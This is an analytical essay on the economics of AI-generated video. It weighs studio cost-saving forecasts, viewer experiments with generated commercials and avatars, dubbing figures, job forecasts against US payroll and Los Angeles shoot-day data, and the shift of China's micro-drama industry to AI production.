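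If AI cuts the cost of the work it affects by 90 per cent, it has to affect a third of the budget to save 30 per cent overall. If it only halves the cost, as Sarandos said of the documentary footage, it has to affect 60 per cent of the budget, which would have to include much of the shoot as well as effects and editing.

McKinsey reports far smaller gains from current productions. Vickers's colleague Alec Wrubel said that producers were seeing productivity improvements of 5 to 10 per cent in some pre-production tasks, such as storyboards, budgets and shot planning. If those tasks account for 10 per cent of a film's budget and people do 10 per cent more work in the same time, the saving is about 0.9 per cent of the budget. Better planning may save more by shortening the shoot, but Wrubel gave no figure for that.

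Vickers did not explain how McKinsey arrived at 30 per cent. He said the most advanced productions plan for AI from the script onward, so he presumably meant a change to the whole process rather than the sum of today's small gains. Some of the tasks he mentioned look easy to automate. For instance, a day's shooting can produce a hundred hours of footage, and people have traditionally watched it and typed in descriptions. Viewers never see those descriptions, so an occasional error does little harm.

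McKinsey also estimates that AI could "address" $10 billion of American spending on original films and programs by 2030. This figure is what producers would spend on work that AI could affect, not the amount they would save. It corresponds to s in the formula. If the cost of that work fell by half, producers would save $5 billion.

McKinsey earns money by advising companies on changes like these, and Vickers urged studios to adopt AI quickly, before their competitors catch up. His forecast may still be right, but the published evidence from productions does not come close to showing savings of 30 per cent of a full film budget.

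### More films or higher profits

On the July 2026 call, a Morgan Stanley analyst asked Sarandos whether AI could reduce Netflix's $20 billion content budget, and suggested that the company might instead spend the savings on more programs and better pay for talent. Sarandos replied that Netflix would probably reinvest the savings in more programs, but did not mention pay.

At an investor conference in December, Ted Sarandos said AI had made David Fincher's *Cliff Booth* possible as well as cheaper, while the creative work remained entirely human. *Ted Sarandos Says AI Made David Fincher's 'Cliff Booth' Possible* (Bryant, 2026) quotes him as saying there is "a way bigger business in better movies" than in cheaper ones.

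Computer-generated imagery offers some support for this. Wrubel compares the first *Star Wars* film, which cost about $60 million in today's money, with *The Rise of Skywalker* (2019), which cost around $600 million. Studios used the new technology to make more elaborate films, and budgets went up. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because the later film belonged to one of the most valuable series in cinema and its producers could count on a huge audience, but blockbusters clearly did not become cheaper when effects did.

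Vickers said that in 2026 some studios and broadcasters approved shows that they would probably have rejected without AI, and that the shows already appear in the companies' financial results. He did not name any of them.

Gerut puts Netflix's spending on programs at $16.2 billion in 2024, $17.1 billion in 2025 and up to $20 billion in 2026. Part of the latest increase pays for live events such as sports, and Netflix might have raised the budget without AI. The company also returned money to shareholders by buying back a record $4.7 billion of its own shares in the second quarter of 2026, helped by a $2.8 billion fee it received when its planned merger with Warner Bros. Discovery collapsed.

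In *Netflix Spent $4.8B On Buybacks Before Cutting 1,000 Jobs*, Lang (2026) contrasts another large share buyback with the October layoffs. Stout, in *Netflix content shake-up and Q3 2026 results*, reports that the layoffs affected about 6 per cent of the workforce and that the chief executives linked the wider shake-up to weak viewing in the United States. Stout does not mention AI as a cause.

These totals cannot show whether Netflix reinvests its savings. If AI saved 1 per cent of the content budget, that would be $200 million, about 4 per cent of what the company spent buying back its own shares in a single quarter. Netflix could spend that much on film-makers or shareholders without visibly changing either total.

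The savings have not led to lower prices for subscribers. Vickers hopes that AI will eventually give viewers more choice for less money, while Lindharth expects larger libraries and higher profits but not lower bills. In the first half of 2026, Netflix changed its prices in markets including the United States, Mexico and Spain, and told shareholders that such changes allow it to reinvest in the service.

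## How viewers respond: experiments and platform data

A generated commercial saves money only if its lower production cost outweighs any sales it loses compared with a filmed one. By Accetturo's figures for the Kalshi spot, a generated commercial would cost about $2,000 and a filmed one about $40,000, a saving of $38,000. That is 3.8 per cent of a $1 million airtime budget, so a company spending that much loses money if the generated spot is more than 3.8 per cent less effective. For a company that spends $20,000 on airtime, the saving exceeds the whole airtime budget, so small advertisers can accept much weaker results than large ones.

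### Generated commercials against filmed ones

Ipsos' *AI Ads Are Good Enough* (2026) describes a test of 20 commercials on 3,000 American viewers. Ten were real commercials for brands such as Cheerios, Fiat and Visa. They dated from before 2021, which ruled out current AI tools, according to Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026). For the other ten, Google's Gemini inferred the brief behind each real commercial and wrote a new shot list, which OpenAI's Sora 2 turned into a video. A professor at Syracuse regenerated faulty versions but did not edit any of the videos. Viewers saw the commercials among distractions, as they would at home.

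The human-made commercials scored 14 per cent higher on an index of short-term sales effect and 17 per cent higher on an index of long-term brand effect. According to Syracuse University, the human-made commercials scored 11 points above Ipsos's short-term benchmark, and the others scored 5 points below it. These scores predict sales from viewers' responses. In more than 1,000 earlier comparisons with market data, Ipsos found that top-scoring commercials raised sales by 44 per cent more than low-scoring ones. If a 14 per cent gap in the score meant a 14 per cent gap in sales, the company with $1 million of airtime would save $38,000 but lose about $140,000 worth of that airtime.

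The comparison favors the human-made commercials in some ways. Major brands had paid for them and chosen to broadcast them, and some viewers may have remembered them. Nobody edited the generated ones, although an advertiser could easily pay an editor. The test included only ten pairs, and results varied between them. Both Cheerios commercials scored near the top of Ipsos's database. The generated ones for Febreze and Herbal Essences did well with a simple problem and solution, while the one for Fiat, which called for rebellious humor, was among the least moving. Ipsos sells this kind of test to advertisers, so it benefits if they worry about weak commercials.

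Few viewers could tell which commercials were AI-generated. Ipsos reports that 25 per cent of those who saw one were at least somewhat confident that AI had made it, while Syracuse University puts the figure at 13 per cent. Neither account explains the difference. Syracuse adds that another 13 per cent suspected the human-made commercials, which would mean that viewers could not tell the two kinds apart.

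Viewers expressed a much stronger dislike of AI advertising in general than of the AI-generated commercials they had seen. When they rated individual commercials, 55 per cent found the human-made ones entertaining, compared with 48 per cent for the generated ones. The gap for "imaginative" was only 3 points. But when Ipsos asked them to compare the two kinds of advertising, 46 per cent said that commercials made without AI were more emotionally engaging, and only 18 per cent chose those made with it. Asking only the general question would greatly exaggerate how badly an unlabeled AI-generated commercial performs.

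Real commercials often mix human and AI work. In an earlier test, *Misfits and the Machine*, Ipsos showed ten commercials to 1,500 people and counted how many of five parts of each commercial used AI: concept, script, sound, visuals and production. Commercials that relied more on people scored 38 per cent above the norm for short-term effect, and those that relied more on AI scored 6 per cent below it. The commercials advertised different products and used different ideas, so the test can't show how much of the gap AI caused.

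### Avatars that greet customers by name

A digital presenter can record a separate message for every customer, which would be too expensive with a filmed one. Kapoor and Kumar (2025), in *Frontiers*, tested such messages on WhatsApp with 21,328 customers of an Indian company that sells eco-friendly products. They randomly assigned each customer to one of three advertisements: a video in which an avatar of the brand's ambassador greeted the customer by name and mentioned a product that suited their past purchases, a personalized picture with text, or a general video that was the same for everyone.

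The share of customers who clicked was 9.4 percentage points higher for the avatar than for the personalized picture, and 6.5 points higher than for the general video, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (2025). Random assignment makes the effect of the avatar ad as a whole credible. But no group received a personal greeting that the ambassador had actually recorded, so the experiment cannot show whether customers would have preferred one. Each customer also saw only one advertisement, and hearing their name in a video may interest them less with repetition.

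Kapoor and Kumar estimate that 10,000 such videos would cost about $13 each with an avatar, compared with about $120 each if the celebrity recorded them all. The $13 includes each video's share of the $120,000 needed to film the celebrity and build the avatar, which requires a recording of 10 to 15 minutes. Hardly any company would pay for 10,000 recordings, so companies mostly use the avatar to make advertisements that would not otherwise exist.

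### Digital hosts in live shopping

In China, hosts sell goods in live video and answer viewers' questions. UBC's *AI salespeople aren't better than humans… yet* (2025) describes a study of 328 products from a fashion retailer on Tmall, a large shopping site. Digital hosts promoted 72 of them, human hosts promoted 74, and the other 182 had no host. The researchers compared how each group's sales changed after the retailer introduced digital hosts. If, for example, sales rose by 10 per cent for products without a host and by 12 per cent for products with a digital host, they would attribute only the 2-point difference to the host.

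Human hosts raised sales significantly compared with no livestream, but digital hosts did not, according to the study's abstract in Nanjing Audit University's *Professor LIU Yahui published a paper in the journal of Information Systems* (2025). The retailer did not assign hosts to products at random, so it may have given its human hosts the products that were easiest to sell.

The second part was a randomized experiment with an online grocer, in which the researchers added features to a basic, cartoon-like host. Better answers to live questions raised the number of products sold by 25 per cent and revenue by 86 per cent. A prize lottery raised them by 17 and 70 per cent. A more human voice and appearance helped less, and only the live answers brought digital hosts level with human ones. Because revenue grew much more than the number of products sold, the average sale must have been about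 50 per cent higher. A few big orders could have contributed to that, so the 25 per cent figure is probably the safer guide. These results suggest that a producer could spend a lot on realistic skin and gain little if the host cannot answer a question about delivery.

Much larger sales figures come from promotional events. AI News reports that a digital copy of Luo Yonghao, one of China's best-known livestream hosts, and a second avatar sold 55 million yuan of goods in a broadcast that lasted more than six hours and drew 13 million viewers. That is about 4 yuan per viewer. Luo's fame and the novelty of the event may have raised sales, and nobody ran the same broadcast with the real Luo for comparison.

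### Clicks on still pictures

The largest click-through studies cover still advertisements. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Taboola, which places advertisements on news sites. In summer 2023, Taboola gave advertisers a free tool that generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 2. The researchers found 4,633 advertisements from 202 advertisers who had launched generated and human-made pictures on the same day for the same product. Comparing these advertisements removes most differences between advertisers, though Taboola's software still influenced who saw each picture.

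Viewers clicked on 0.76 per cent of the generated advertisements shown and 0.65 per cent of the human-made ones. Once the researchers compared only advertisements from the same campaign and day, the difference was no longer significant. They then had five people rate how artificial each picture looked, on a scale that they converted to run from 0 (definitely human-made) to 1 (definitely AI). Their estimates give this relation:

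ln(R) = 0.287 − 0.518 · a

Here a is the rating, and R is the odds of a click on a generated picture divided by the odds for a human-made picture with the same rating. Click rates are so low that R is almost the same as the ratio of the click rates. At a = 0, R is 1.33, so a generated picture that looks entirely human-made gets about 33 per cent more clicks. At a = 1, R is 0.79, or about 21 per cent fewer clicks. The two kinds get clicked at the same rate when a is about 0.55. The generated pictures had an average rating of 0.49, which is why the overall difference was close to zero.

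Exner and colleagues controlled for features such as color and sharpness, but they could not randomly assign how artificial a picture looked. A garish picture may look artificial and also put people off for other reasons, so the results do not show that viewers recognized AI and responded badly to it. The researchers also found no significant difference in purchases per click.

Other studies have found clearer advantages for AI. Dataiads' *Impact of visual generative AI on advertising effectiveness* reports a field test on Google's network of banner advertisements, with 105,999 views. People clicked on 3.73 per cent of the advertisements by human experts and 4.44 per cent of the fully generated ones, a gain of 19 per cent. Using AI to modify a human design brought no significant improvement, according to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*. In an Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities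 company, generated pictures had an average click rate of 0.98 per cent, compared with 0.65 per cent for a professional designer's (INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign*). But the researchers used software that learned from viewers' responses which generated pictures worked best, so part of that gain comes from testing and selection.

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) found that working with AI to make advertisements had no significant overall effect on clicks or viewing time. It did improve the advertisements' text, which raised clicks on the social network X by about 1 per cent.

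The advantage of making many versions cheaply should partly carry over from still images to video, because an advertiser can generate ten openings and keep the one that gets the most clicks. The click rates for still images do not carry over, because a video also has to get movement, speech and the cuts between shots right. Clicks are also a poor measure of commercials meant to make people remember a brand months later.

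### The effect of a label

Some viewers in the Google test were also told that AI had made the advertisement, which reduced clicks by 31.5 per cent, according to NYU Stern. HackerNoon's *Surprising study reveals the right way to use visual AI in advertising* describes this as a drop relative to the human experts' advertisements, which had a click rate of 3.73 per cent. That would put the rate for labeled AI advertisements at about 2.6 per cent, which is 42 per cent below the 4.44 per cent for unlabeled ones. If the drop is instead relative to the unlabeled AI advertisements, the labeled rate is about 3.0 per cent. In both cases, the labeled AI advertisements had a lower click rate than the human experts' advertisements.

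*LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) offers weaker evidence of the same kind. Participants saw two advertisements for an invented phone side by side, one made by humans and one by AI, and chose the AI version 59.1 per cent of the time. The paper reports a penalty of 21.2 percentage points when participants recognized the AI version. However, they guessed which advertisement was AI-generated only after choosing, so some may have attributed the one they liked less to AI.

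Labels may matter less for video, or they may matter more because a human face and voice lead viewers to expect a real person. They may also lose their effect once most advertisements carry them. Alongside its test of commercials, Ipsos cites a general finding that 79 per cent of people say companies should have to disclose their use of AI. Advertisers therefore have a reason to resist a rule that most people support, and disclosure laws could reduce the savings from AI.

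### What six editors found in 70 commercials

In *How Do Professional Editors Evaluate the Editing Quality of AI-Generated Cinematic Video Ads?*, Law, Li and Narechania (2026) asked six professional editors to identify the shots that spoil a commercial, which most viewers judge as a whole. The study concentrated on "cinematic" advertisements, which use images and music to create a mood instead of showing how a product solves a problem.

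The researchers first collected 124 popular advertisements from Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and classified 36 of them as cinematic. They added 63 more from other brands and measured all 99. The average ad lasted 17.9 seconds and had about 15 shots of 1.2 seconds each, compared with about four seconds per shot in a modern film.

They used these findings to instruct two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. For each of 35 real brands, each model planned a commercial shot by shot, including the camera movement, sound, captions and cuts. Seedance 2.0 then turned the 70 plans into 15-second videos. The researchers had also tried Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0, but those models often left out several shots, so the editors saw only the output of the model that followed the plans best of the three.

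The editors had between five and thirteen years of experience. For each commercial they wrote what worked, what was weak or missing and how they would edit it differently, with a separate space for other comments. The researchers then interviewed each of them for an hour and sorted the 870 sentences they had written. Six subjects accounted for 648 of them:

| Subject | Sentences | Commercials | An editor liked | An editor criticized |
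|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development of the story | 139 | 46 | A showroom shot that sets the scene for Warby Parker glasses | A Toyota key turning before the driver reaches the car |
| Sound and picture | 135 | 51 | A cut from one Adidas runner to a crowd on a heavy bass note | New Balance music that never builds to a climax |
| Composition, captions and color | 114 | 41 | Dark blue tones that suit Mercedes-Benz | A caption across a model's face for Glossier |
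| Continuity between shots | 99 | 39 | A bouncing basketball that becomes a kicked soccer ball | Three nearly identical shots of an eye for Dior, which seem to stutter |
| Message and brand | 97 | 38 | Friends drinking Aperol in a Mediterranean village | A Nike shoe in a commercial for its rival Lululemon |
| Rhythm | 64 | 30 | Few cuts in a yoga commercial | Hectic cuts in a Casper commercial about sleep |

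These counts include praise, so they do not show how often the commercials failed. The editors also noticed obvious errors, such as a car driving backward and a woman walking forward with her head facing backward.

Many of the complaints concern the choice and order of shots, which editors ordinarily handle. Swapping the two Toyota shots would take minutes. Other repairs are harder because Seedance produces picture, captions and sound together, so moving a caption may mean painting out the old one or generating the shot again. The results suggest that an advertiser who does without a camera crew still needs an editor, at least if the advertiser cares about such faults.

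Law and colleagues did not set out to measure whether the commercials were good enough. They included no human-made commercials for comparison, and asking what is weak or missing would produce criticism of almost any advertisement. Two editors judged seven commercials each and four judged fourteen each, so each of the 70 commercials had only one judge, and the study cannot show whether another editor would have agreed. No ordinary viewers took part, so it is unknown whether the Toyota mistake would reduce sales.

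### How much dubbed video people watch

In December 2025, an average of more than 6 million viewers a day watched at least ten minutes of auto-dubbed video, according to YouTube's *Unlocking a global audience with auto dubbing*, so many people accept dubbed speech for at least that long. In May 2026, YouTube still cited the December figure and said that millions of channels used auto-dubbing (PPC Land's *YouTube auto dubbing tops 6m daily viewers, expands to 27 languages* (2026)).

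Rijo cites two earlier figures. In February 2025, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said that viewers who chose a dubbed language accounted for more than 40 per cent of watch time on videos with dubbed audio. In the company's trial of human-recorded soundtracks, over 25 per cent of watch time came from languages other than the video's main one. The two percentages cover different channels and periods, and Mohan's figure may include human dubs, so they do not show that machine dubs are more popular than human ones.

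All of these numbers come from YouTube, and no outsider has audited them. They do not separate viewers who would have read subtitles if there had been no dub from those who would have watched something else. They also do not show how many viewers heard the synthetic voice and left within a minute.

A fair test of dubbing would randomly assign viewers of the same series to a human or a machine dub and count how many finish the season. The listening tests by Federico and colleagues and by Choi and colleagues used short clips to compare machine dubs with one another. They can show which software is better, but not how many viewers a streaming service would lose by replacing dubbing actors with software.

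### Protests and viewing figures

After fans protested, Prime Video withdrew most of its AI anime dubs within days, although a complaint from the publisher Kadokawa that it had not approved one of the dubs may have mattered as much as the fans' anger. Ipsos attributes the backlash against brands caught using AI to an "informed minority" with enough reach to do damage. That is plausible, but Ipsos's test did not measure how many people were angry or whether they stopped buying the brands' products.

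People also protest based on what they believe about a video, and they may be wrong. Fans complained that the *Ramayana* trailer used AI voices, but people had performed them. Conversely, most viewers in the Ipsos test did not recognize generated commercials as AI-made, so they had nothing to protest. A producer who relies only on complaints will mainly learn which uses of AI people have noticed.

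Video length probably matters too. A viewer can enjoy a 15-second commercial without caring about anyone in it, and can put up with a flat voice in a cooking video because the recipe is still useful. A two-hour drama depends on the audience believing the characters' emotions, such as a sister's anger at her brother. Chinese audiences watch AI-made serials, but the episodes last only a minute or two.

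Neither the protests nor the viewing figures show how many people would choose the human version if both cost the same. Viewers of the withdrawn anime dubs may have wanted human actors, or just better software. People who watch dubbed videos on YouTube may be content with the synthetic voice, or may only tolerate it because no other is available.

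## Job forecasts compared with employment records

AI reduces the labor needed for each minute of video. It can also make video cheaper, so customers may buy more of it. Total employment rises or falls depending on which effect is larger.

### Labor per minute and demand for video

Let λ be the labor that a minute of video needs with AI, as a fraction of what it needed before, and let c be the new price as a fraction of the old one. The price elasticity of demand, ε, is roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. If ε stays constant, customers buy c^(−ε) times as many minutes. Total labor is labor per minute times the number of minutes, so it changes by the factor:

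m = λ · c^(−ε)

Suppose a minute takes a twentieth of the labor and costs a tenth of the price, so λ = 0.05 and c = 0.1. An industry that employed 1,000 people would then change as follows:

| Elasticity, ε | Minutes of video | People employed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 158 |
| 1 | 10 times as many | 500 |
| 1.3 | 20 times as many | 998 |
| 2 | 100 times as many | 5,000 |

Employment stays the same if ε = ln λ / ln c, which is about 1.3 here. Customers would have to spend twice as much in total as before, because each dollar pays for half as much labor. If producers keep much of the saving as profit and the price only halves, ε has to be about 4.3 for employment to stay the same.

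ε is hard to guess for a fall in price this large. An advertiser might want fifty versions of a commercial, but people have limited time to watch films. McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production*, from early 2026, projects that viewing time will level off and that American spending on original programs will fall by 2 per cent a year, before any effect of AI.

Each occupation has its own λ. If advertisers order ten times as many commercials and an editor spends half as long on each, the work for editors grows fivefold. But if the commercials need no camera operator, λ for that job is zero, and camera operators get no work from them however many are ordered.

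### The forecast of 204,000 affected jobs

The best-known job forecast is CVL Economics' *Future Unscripted* (2024), which estimated that generative AI would adversely affect 203,800 American entertainment jobs by 2026. The Animation Guild, a union, commissioned it with the Concept Art Association, the Human Artistry Campaign and the National Cartoonists Society Foundation. All four represent or support artists, so they had some interest in a high estimate.

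CVL Economics surveyed 300 executives and managers in six industries in November and December 2023, asking what share of jobs AI would consolidate or replace within three years. It combined their answers with official employment statistics and data on the tasks and skills in each occupation. The resulting estimate for film, television and animation was 118,500 jobs, or 21.4 per cent of the total. The estimate excludes freelancers, which makes it too low. It also doesn't subtract any new jobs that AI creates, so it is too high as a measure of net job losses.

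The Los Angeles Times (2024) explained that a job counted as affected if AI consolidated, replaced or eliminated a significant amount of its tasks, and CVL Economics warned that the figure "doesn't necessarily translate to 204,000 job losses". C21Media's *Generative AI revolution could impact 200,000-plus jobs in US, survey suggests* nevertheless said that the jobs "will be lost or severely affected". CVL Economics is partly responsible for the confusion, since its own summary also calls them "displaced" jobs.

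Three quarters of the survey's respondents said that AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their division, which is hard to believe because only a quarter of the businesses had an AI program in place. Staff may have used ChatGPT without a formal program, but some respondents were probably describing what they expected to happen.

The managers' views on particular jobs are more useful. About a third of the managers in film, television and animation expected displacement among sound editors and 3D modelers, and about a quarter expected it among compositors. Only 15 per cent expected it among storyboard artists and animators.

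Forty-four per cent of the business leaders thought AI would produce convincing foreign-language dialogue within three years. Forecasting the effect on dubbing actors' jobs would also require estimates of how many distributors would use the software, and how many of those would otherwise have paid for a human dub.

### McKinsey's $60 billion

McKinsey forecast changes in revenue rather than jobs. Its researchers interviewed more than 20 media leaders and studied earlier changes in technology. In three of these (stage plays to cinema, scheduled television to streaming, and long videos to short ones), established companies lost an average of 35 per cent of their revenue within five years of wide adoption. McKinsey applied that percentage to forecast revenue and estimated that about $60 billion a year could move to other companies, which implies total forecast revenue of about $170 billion a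 year.

The estimate applies only if AI creates new formats and its use overtakes that of existing technology, and McKinsey does not predict when that would happen. An average of three cases is also weak evidence, especially when one of them is the arrival of cinema. McKinsey names no outside sponsor for the research.

Revenue that leaves a studio can still pay wages elsewhere. If $1 billion moves to AI studios and λ/c is 0.5, as in the example above, it would pay for about half as much labor as before. Total revenue may also fall. McKinsey calculates that if open video platforms took another 5 per cent of American film and television viewing, distributors would lose $13.2 billion and the platforms would gain only $7.5 billion, because they earn less per hour of viewing.

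### American payroll figures

US payroll jobs in film and video production fell 36 per cent from a peak of 289,100 in October 2022 to 185,200 in February 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026).

Single months are unreliable. The count rose by 13,500 in January 2026 and fell by 15,000 in February. Averaging December, January and February of each winter removes some of this noise:

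| Winter | Average production jobs | Change from a year earlier | What had happened since the previous winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 281,600 | – | Recovery from the pandemic |
| 2022–23 | 246,000 | −12.7% | OpenAI released ChatGPT |
| 2023–24 | 230,300 | −6.4% | Writers and actors went on strike and returned |
| 2024–25 | 198,200 | −13.9% | A burst of delayed productions ended |
| 2025–26 | 190,700 | −3.8% | Google released Veo 3 and OpenAI released Sora 2 |

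The decline started before the strikes. In April 2023, the month before the writers walked out, the industry had 37,300 fewer jobs than at its peak. Employment fell to 204,100 that October, recovered to 232,800 by February 2024 and then dropped below its strike level before the end of the year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics names the strikes as one cause of the downward trend. They explain the 2023 dip well, but they don't on their own explain why employment fell again a year after the strikes ended.

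Up to February 2026, jobs disappeared most slowly in the year when video models improved most. *ChatGPT and Tech Jobs* (Cloud Y, 2026) similarly finds that payroll data do not support blaming ChatGPT for job losses in the information sector as a whole, which includes film.

In January 2024, CVL Economics forecast that tasks would change in 21.4 per cent of film, television and animation jobs, or 118,500 of 555,000. Official figures show that production jobs fell by 19.5 per cent between then and February 2026. The similarity between the percentages is a coincidence and does not confirm the forecast. The consultancy's category had more than twice as many jobs as the official one, and all 118,500 jobs could have changed without any being lost.

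Payroll figures also omit the self-employed. A yearly index that includes them, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Information*, fell by 16 per cent between 2022 and 2025, but by only 1.4 per cent in 2025. The index covers cinemas as well as production, and it counts jobs rather than days of work, so a freelance compositor whose bookings fall from 200 days a year to 80 still counts as one job.

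More recent figures are worse. Manfredi (2026), in *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June*, reports 321,700 jobs in a wider category that also includes cinemas, distributors, recording studios and specialist effects and editing companies. In August 2023, when both writers and actors were on strike, the same category had 390,000 jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries*.

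Production and cinemas together had 302,100 jobs in February 2026. If they had stayed at that level until June, the rest of the category would have had 19,600 jobs, compared with 62,500 in August 2023. That drop of more than two thirds seems too large, so production probably lost many more jobs after February. But some of the loss may well have been in effects and editing, where AI tools are most common, and the combined total does not show how much.

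### Fewer series, and more of them made abroad

Streaming companies cut back after 2022. *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026) reports on a Los Angeles County study that counted 260 American streaming series in 2019, 539 in 2022 and 414 in 2025, a fall of 23 per cent since 2022. Over the same period, the average annual number of production jobs nationally fell by 31 per cent. If streaming series were typical of the whole industry and each employed as many people as before, the cutbacks would account for most of the lost jobs. Shorter seasons would reduce jobs further without changing the number of series.

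Spending followed a similar pattern. ProdPro's *2026 TV & Film Outlook Report* estimates that film and series spending fell from $24.6 billion in the first half of 2024 to $22.3 billion in the first half of 2025. The 2024 figure is an unusually high starting point because producers were catching up after the strikes. ProdPro estimates budgets with its own model, so these are not audited totals.

American crews have lost work to other countries too. Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink* (2026) summarizes a study that several unions commissioned. Over a quarter of a century, the share of the major studios' film cast and crew who worked on films shot at least partly in the United States fell from 72 to 43 per cent. For television, it fell from 86 to 58 per cent. If the studios had employed the same number of people worldwide throughout,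 the fall in film would mean a 40 per cent loss of American work, even without any automation.

*Hollywood Spends More Than Half of Its Film Budgets Outside the US* (Fuster, 2026) notes that the unions published the study while the industry was lobbying Congress for a federal tax incentive. A tax incentive helps against competition from other countries but does nothing about AI, so the lobbying gave the unions a reason to emphasize foreign competition. Still, it is much easier to establish where a film was shot than whether software replaced someone on it.

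Los Angeles has lost work to other American states as well as to foreign countries. According to Hall, the county study attributes more than three quarters of the fall in film production in Los Angeles to lost market share. CVL Economics, which made the AI forecast, was one of the study's three producers. The county's share of streaming series fell from 34.6 per cent in 2019 to 23.6 per cent in 2025. That works out at about 98 series, up from 90 in 2019, but the county would have had 143 if it had kept its 2019 share.

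### Filming days in Los Angeles

FilmLA, the non-profit that coordinates film permits in the Los Angeles area, counts shoot days, each of which is permission for one crew to film on location during a 24-hour period. FilmLA's *Rising California Film & TV Tax Credit Productions Signal Growing Industry Momentum* reports 19,694 shoot days for 2025, 16.1 per cent fewer than in 2024. The decline slowed to 3.3 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, according to FilmLA's *Encouraging Signs for LA Area Filming* (2026), but was 12.7 per cent in the second quarter and 4.8 per cent in the third.

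Comparisons with longer periods are less certain. *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3* (Fuster, 2026) puts third-quarter filming nearly 29 per cent below the five-year average, while *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* (MyNewsLA, 2026) puts it about 38.5 per cent below the average for earlier third quarters.

Commercials are the obvious place to look for an effect of AI, because a fully generated commercial needs no location at all. FilmLA's *California Film Tax Incentives Continue to Create Job Opportunities in Scripted Production* (2026) and the third-quarter figures from MyNewsLA give these totals for April to September:

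| Category | Shoot days, 2025 | Shoot days, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercials | 1,360 | 1,105 | −19% |
| Reality television | 1,773 | 1,306 | −26% |
| Television drama | about 1,327 | 1,226 | −8% |
| Feature films | 1,075 | 976 | −9% |

The study of digital shopping hosts compared changes in sales between groups of products, a method called difference-in-differences. Shoot days allow a similar comparison. Reality television is a plausible comparison group for commercials because a program about real people still has to film them. Commercials did about 8 percentage points better than reality television, so by this test AI did no harm, but they did 11 points worse than television drama.

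The two results conflict because neither comparison group is similar enough to commercials. California subsidizes drama through tax credits, and productions with credits accounted for 49 per cent of drama shoot days in the third quarter of 2026, up from 21 per cent a year earlier. Commercials do not qualify for the credits, so advertisers had more reason to film elsewhere whether or not they used AI. Reality television has been shrinking for years for separate reasons.

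A better study would follow individual advertisers and compare those that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it later. It could also follow workers in different jobs at the same production companies, such as rotoscope artists and electricians. Both lose work when a series is cancelled, but only the artists could lose work to software that traces outlines. Such a study needs records that link AI use to particular productions or people, which permits and industry payrolls don't contain.

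Shoot days also don't reflect crew size, and they leave out studio work. If an advertiser uses AI to cut a crew from forty people to ten, the permit still counts as one day. If the actress runs for her train in a studio and software adds the station behind her, the count leaves out that day, although a crew was at work. Shoot days can also overstate gains in work. Those for online content rose by 16 per cent in the third quarter, which MyNewsLA links to short and vertical programs. These shoots are usually small, so a day of them replaces only part of the work lost on a day of drama.

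### What the records can rule out

The United States lost 103,900 production jobs between October 2022 and February 2026, 92,300 of them by November 2024, the month before OpenAI released the first version of Sora to the public. AI video therefore did not start the decline and was not its main cause. No AI tool could replace a film crew at that point, although producers already had AI for rotoscoping, scripts and concept art, which may have eliminated some jobs.

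The later losses are harder to interpret. Production jobs fell by 7,500 between the last two winters in the table, but AI could have displaced more than that, because tax credits or new productions may have offset some of the losses. AI could also have prevented a recovery. If a producer generated scenes in 2026 instead of hiring fifty people again, there would be no layoffs to count.

Small occupations can shrink sharply without visibly changing these totals. If 2,000 people lost all their work, production employment would fall by about 1 per cent, and the official count changed by more than seven times as much between January and February 2026. Many of the people most exposed to AI do not appear in the production series. The official classification puts specialist effects companies in a separate industry, and American payroll data do not include a dubbing actor in Berlin who loses a role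 to a voice clone.

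## China's micro-dramas after the move to AI production

While American film jobs declined over several years, Chinese producers of micro-dramas, short serials made for phones, moved most of their new output from live action to AI within a few months in early 2026. At almost the same time, however, the leading platform withdrew funding from many live-action producers.

No official statistics cover the industry's workforce, according to the Peking University report *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告* (张, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026). The evidence therefore comes from trade associations, data companies, studios and workers.

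### The boom before 2026

张 and colleagues put the micro-drama market at less than 1 billion yuan in 2020 and about 100 billion yuan, or $15 billion, in 2025. A complete series lasts one to two hours. A crew of 60 to 90 people usually shot one in 5 to 10 days, whereas a conventional television drama often employs more than 200 people. Caixin's *How AI Took Over China's Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026) describes smaller productions, with nearly 40 people, three to five days of shooting and a budget of 300,000 to 400,000 yuan ($45,000 to $60,000). *中国微短剧行业发展白皮书（2025）* (2025), a white paper from the China Netcasting Services Association, gives a higher budget range of 400,000 to 700,000 yuan for an ordinary series.

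Hengdian, a town of just over 200,000 people in eastern China, has large replicas of imperial palaces, and crews shot about 90 per cent of period micro-dramas there. Micro-dramas made up 68 per cent of the town's location rental income in 2024, according to CRI's *Beyond Hengdian* (2026). Crews made 4,016 micro-dramas there in 2025, according to the Shanghai magazine 新民周刊 (2026). Zhengzhou and Xi'an, inland cities with cheaper space and labor, became the other main centers.

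Pay rose with demand. Leading actors earned 1,000 to 2,000 yuan a day on the sets that 新民周刊 visited in late 2023. In 2025 one expensive production paid its lead 70,000 yuan. Extras typically earned 80 to 150 yuan.

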